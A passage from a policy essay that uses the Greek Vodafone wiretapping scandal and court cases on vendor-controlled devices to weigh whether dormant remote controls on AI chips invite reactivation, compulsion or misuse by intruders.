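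If this account is true, the Greek case is a clear example of reactivation after permission had ended. Even then, no legal authority would have lapsed, because a private understanding between two governments is not a decree. But the account depends on one unnamed person. A former Greek official told Kathimerini that it made sense, which does not confirm it, and two former NSA leaders declined to discuss it. It also fits poorly with The Independent's report that the intruders targeted the prime minister and other officials from just before the Games, since in this account that targeting began only after the Games.

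### From one case to a general argument

According to Spinellis in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin and Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994, both argued that interception functions built into a network become inviting targets for abuse. Bellovin discussed this wider lesson in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007). Neither limited the argument to dormant functions.

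Legal scholars discuss a related problem called function creep, in which a system comes to serve purposes beyond its original one. Bert-Jaap Koops argues in *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021) that it differs from ordinary innovation because it changes a system fundamentally while the people responsible treat the change as minor, so nobody holds the debate it deserves. The Greek taps do not fit this description well, because the exchange copied calls as Ericsson had designed it to do, but the wrong people received them. A better example would be a chip designer that turned a location check into a kill switch through a routine firmware release.

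Jonathan Zittrain's *The Future of the Internet* (2008) is about the devices that make such changes easy. Zittrain calls them tethered appliances, meaning products the vendor can still alter after selling them. Governments and courts can then regulate people's behaviour by giving orders to the vendor, without dealing with each owner.

Someone who argues that a dormant control invites reuse may be making any of four claims: that reactivating a control is cheaper and faster than installing one, that it needs fewer people's consent, that courts can compel the key holder to do it, or that intruders can use a control already in place. There is direct evidence about intruders, and some about courts. The claim about speed depends mainly on estimates, and the claim about consent mainly on reasoning.

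### Speed and cost

CNAS and Ansari give the same time range for developing a new hardware control for AI chips. Including the time the new chips would need to spread, the total is five and a half to eight years. Work that starts from existing hardware and keys can be much faster.

| Task | What already existed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Put a new control into AI chip hardware | Some of the necessary security features | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread |
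| Write software to remove an iPhone's limits on passcode guesses | The phone's signature check and Apple's signing key | 2 to 4 weeks, by Apple's estimate |
| Supply Vodafone Greece with lawful wiretapping software | The copying function in the exchanges | 18 days from order to delivery |

The last row comes from the timeline in Prevelakis and Spinellis. After the scandal, Vodafone ordered the missing software on 31 October 2005 and received it 18 days later, on 18 November. The company would still have needed time to set it up, but the wait was far shorter than the time needed to design a new exchange.

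The table exaggerates the advantage of dormant code, because it compares new hardware with new software. A government could also ask for a new control in firmware alone. CNAS suggests that designers could use a firmware update to send an early version of an operating licence to chips already abroad. This would be weaker than a control in hardware, but it would not take years to spread. If a designer can add a licence check to existing chips, reusing the old check saves only the work of writing and testing a new one.

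Most of the time saved therefore comes from keeping the signing key and the hardware that accepts it. If a legislature ordered a designer to delete the old code but let the designer keep the key, that would delay reactivation by weeks or perhaps months. Blowing a fuse that the function depended on could delay reactivation by years, because the government would then have to wait for new chips.

A signed release also has no effect until owners install it. This was a serious obstacle for web servers, which thousands of administrators ran independently. It would probably be a smaller obstacle for AI chips, because large companies own many of them and firmware often comes bundled with other software the owners want. Nobody has measured how long it takes to reactivate a control across many chips, so this comparison is an estimate.

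Reactivating a dormant control can also take considerable work, even if it takes less than installing a new one. The Greek intruders still had to write thousands of lines of code in a programming language that few people know. The dormant function spared them from building their own call-copying system, but they had to operate and conceal it.

### Consent

Introducing a new hardware control gives many people a chance to object. A legislature has to pass a law, designers have to change their products, and customers may buy from somebody else. For the most advanced AI chips, CNAS expects the United States to coordinate with allies such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Once the chips are in use, the holder of the signing key may be able to restore a control with only one official's agreement, or without anyone else's agreement.

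Foreign buyers lose the most from this change. Ansari notes that many states would find it unacceptable for one authority to be able to disable chips remotely. A state that objects can refuse the chips or demand different terms before it buys them, but afterwards it can do little more than refuse updates.

The Greek government's lawful route was slow because it required consent. The minister thought the work would take the phone companies a week, but fifteen months passed between the ministry's meeting with them and the decree, which the intruders did not need. According to the former US official, the NSA got the Greek government's approval to install the taps, then turned them back on without asking anyone in Athens. If true, this would be even stronger evidence, but it comes from one anonymous source, so it cannot be given much weight.

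Designers can also build a consent requirement into the device. Under the FlexHEG proposal, restoring an old rule would take as many signatures as introducing it did. The claim that reactivating a rule needs less consent than introducing it is therefore true of chips with one key holder, but not of every design.

### Compulsion

Zittrain discusses two US cases in which courts considered making a company use its control over products that customers already had. In one, the FBI wanted to listen to conversations in a car through its built-in emergency phone system. The company that ran the system could open a connection to a stolen car and hear the people inside. It complied with the first court order but objected to the next. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled for the company because the eavesdropping stopped the emergency service from working. The court did not decide whether such an order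 would be allowed if the service kept working.

The other case was a patent dispute between the recorder company TiVo and the satellite broadcaster EchoStar. In 2006 a judge in Texas ordered EchoStar to disable recording in most of the disputed set-top boxes, including those in the homes of customers, who had not broken any law or taken part in the case. An appeals court suspended the order while EchoStar appealed, and the companies eventually settled.

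These cases and the San Bernardino order against Apple show that courts will sometimes order a company to use such an ability. They are weaker evidence that the orders survive a challenge. They also concern products in active use, so they do not show that a dormant function makes an order more likely. The main reason to expect that it does is still the legal argument that an existing function makes an order less burdensome.

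### Intruders

The Greek taps show that intruders can use a dormant function. The export ciphers behind the FREAK and Logjam attacks were also leftover code that outsiders could exploit, although only researchers are known to have done so.

It is less clear that dormant functions are at greater risk than active ones. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into American phone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders. Those companies used their systems for handling such requests every day.

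Dormancy probably helped the Greek intruders avoid detection. Without a management system, Vodafone had no list of lawful taps to compare with the activity in its exchanges, and no staff assigned to make the comparison. Prevelakis and Spinellis think this is partly why the taps stayed hidden for months. The comparison might still have failed, because the intruders kept the tapped numbers out of the exchange's official list. But Vodafone should have had no taps at all, so anyone who found one would have had proof of a crime.

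An AI chip would be harder to misuse in the same way. The intruders took advantage of a feature of Vodafone's exchanges that let technicians alter the software while it was running, without interrupting phone service. On a chip with secure boot, an intruder would have to steal the signing key, find a flaw in the approved firmware or attack the hardware directly. CNAS warns that companies do not usually design today's commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip.

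### Whether political demand matters more than cost

One reply is that governments reactivate controls when they badly want them, and that how easy it is to do so makes little difference. There is good evidence for this. When the US export control statute expired, presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force. In Iran, getting permission for new cameras took far longer than installing them. Ease alone doesn't lead to reuse either. Windows Vista could apparently enforce the annulled broadcast flag, but no station is known to have used that function.

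The time it takes to introduce a control still matters when the demand for it is short-lived. After a terrorist attack or a serious AI accident, a government might want emergency limits on chips within weeks. If the limits required new hardware, they would take at least five and a half years, leaving time for an election and a calmer debate. If they required only one firmware release, they could be in force before the legislature had met. So the reply seems right about why governments want a control back, but it understates how often delay stops them from getting it.

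### Whether reversibility makes it easier to let go

A government may be more willing to let a control lapse if it knows it could bring the control back. On this argument, requiring permanent retirement could keep controls in force for longer, because a legislature that would have to destroy an expensive system might instead renew the law every few years in case it needed the system later.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from treaties, not devices. The snapback procedure for restoring UN resolutions against Iran probably made the 2015 nuclear agreement easier for Western governments to accept, and they used it in September 2025. Being able to restore a control may make governments more willing to end it, but it also means the people who were subject to the control can be less sure that it will not return.

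The same consideration affects whether people accept a control in the first place. A buyer in Malaysia might agree more readily to location checks on its chips if the designer could prove that it would permanently disable the checks on a set date.

### Whether to keep a control in reserve

The CNAS report argues for having a control ready before anyone needs it, because installed mechanisms would allow "rapid and flexible responses to new developments and threats". This argument is clearly strong for AI, where a danger could emerge faster than chipmakers could design new hardware. A government that had retired its only means of limiting large training runs might regret being unable to respond quickly.

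The Athens Olympics were the kind of occasion for which a government might want to keep a wiretapping function in reserve. The authorities feared an attack, and Vodafone's exchanges contained one that could have helped the police, its intended users. The intruders had access to it during the Games, but the police could not lawfully use it because there was no decree and Vodafone had no system for managing taps.

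Besides the code, a useful reserve therefore needs a law that states who may use it and when, an operator who tests it, and someone outside the operator who checks for unauthorised use. These cost money every year, and a legislature that has just ended the law behind a control has little reason to keep paying. A control that survives by default will therefore probably lack most of these protections. The argument supports a deliberate reserve much better than leaving an old control in place.

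### Whether unused controls stop working

Unmaintained software often stops working when the systems around it change, and people lose keys they no longer use. Dormant controls might therefore disappear without anyone having to retire them.

The Greek intruders had trouble maintaining their own software. Their January 2005 update caused the fault that exposed them, and in February a routine upgrade of one exchange wiped out their code there. But the copying function was part of Ericsson's product, and Ericsson maintained it with the rest of it. Prevelakis and Spinellis observe that old software stays in phone exchanges as companies add new features, and that some of it dates back 20 or 30 years. The weak export ciphers also still worked 15 years after the rules behind them ended.

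Whether a key gets lost depends on what else it is used for. An AI chip designer signs every firmware release with its key, so it will look after the key for as long as it supports the chips. A licensing office might well lose a key it used only for licences once the office closed. That loss would not safely retire the control on a fail-closed chip. It would be a disaster for the owner, because the chip stops working without a valid licence.

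Decay also hinders a lawful operator more than it hinders an intruder. A government that wanted to restore a control would need it to work reliably on thousands of machines, whereas an intruder may need it to work on only a few and benefits if nobody has fixed its security flaws for years.

### Whether the known cases are typical

People study the controls that cause scandals, not the ones that sit dormant until the equipment is scrapped, so the known cases may make the risk look larger than it is. Ericsson checked its equipment in other countries and did not find the intruders' software anywhere else. Many phone exchanges contain wiretapping functions, but few cases of serious misuse are publicly known.

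There is also an error in the other direction, because successful secret reuse goes undiscovered. The Greek taps ran for more than five months before anything went wrong, and they were discovered only because of a mistake in an update. More careful intruders might have removed their software after a year and left no sign of it. A former NSA official told Kathimerini that agencies never remove such software once they have installed it.

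To estimate how often reuse happens, somebody would have to list the controls that became dormant in a given period and find out what happened to each one. No such study seems to exist. The known cases therefore show that reuse is possible and how it happens, but not how likely it is. AI chips could eventually provide better data than phone exchanges, because attestation lets an owner record which firmware each chip is running. But somebody would have to keep collecting those records after the law behind the control ended, and the duty to collect them would probably end with the law.
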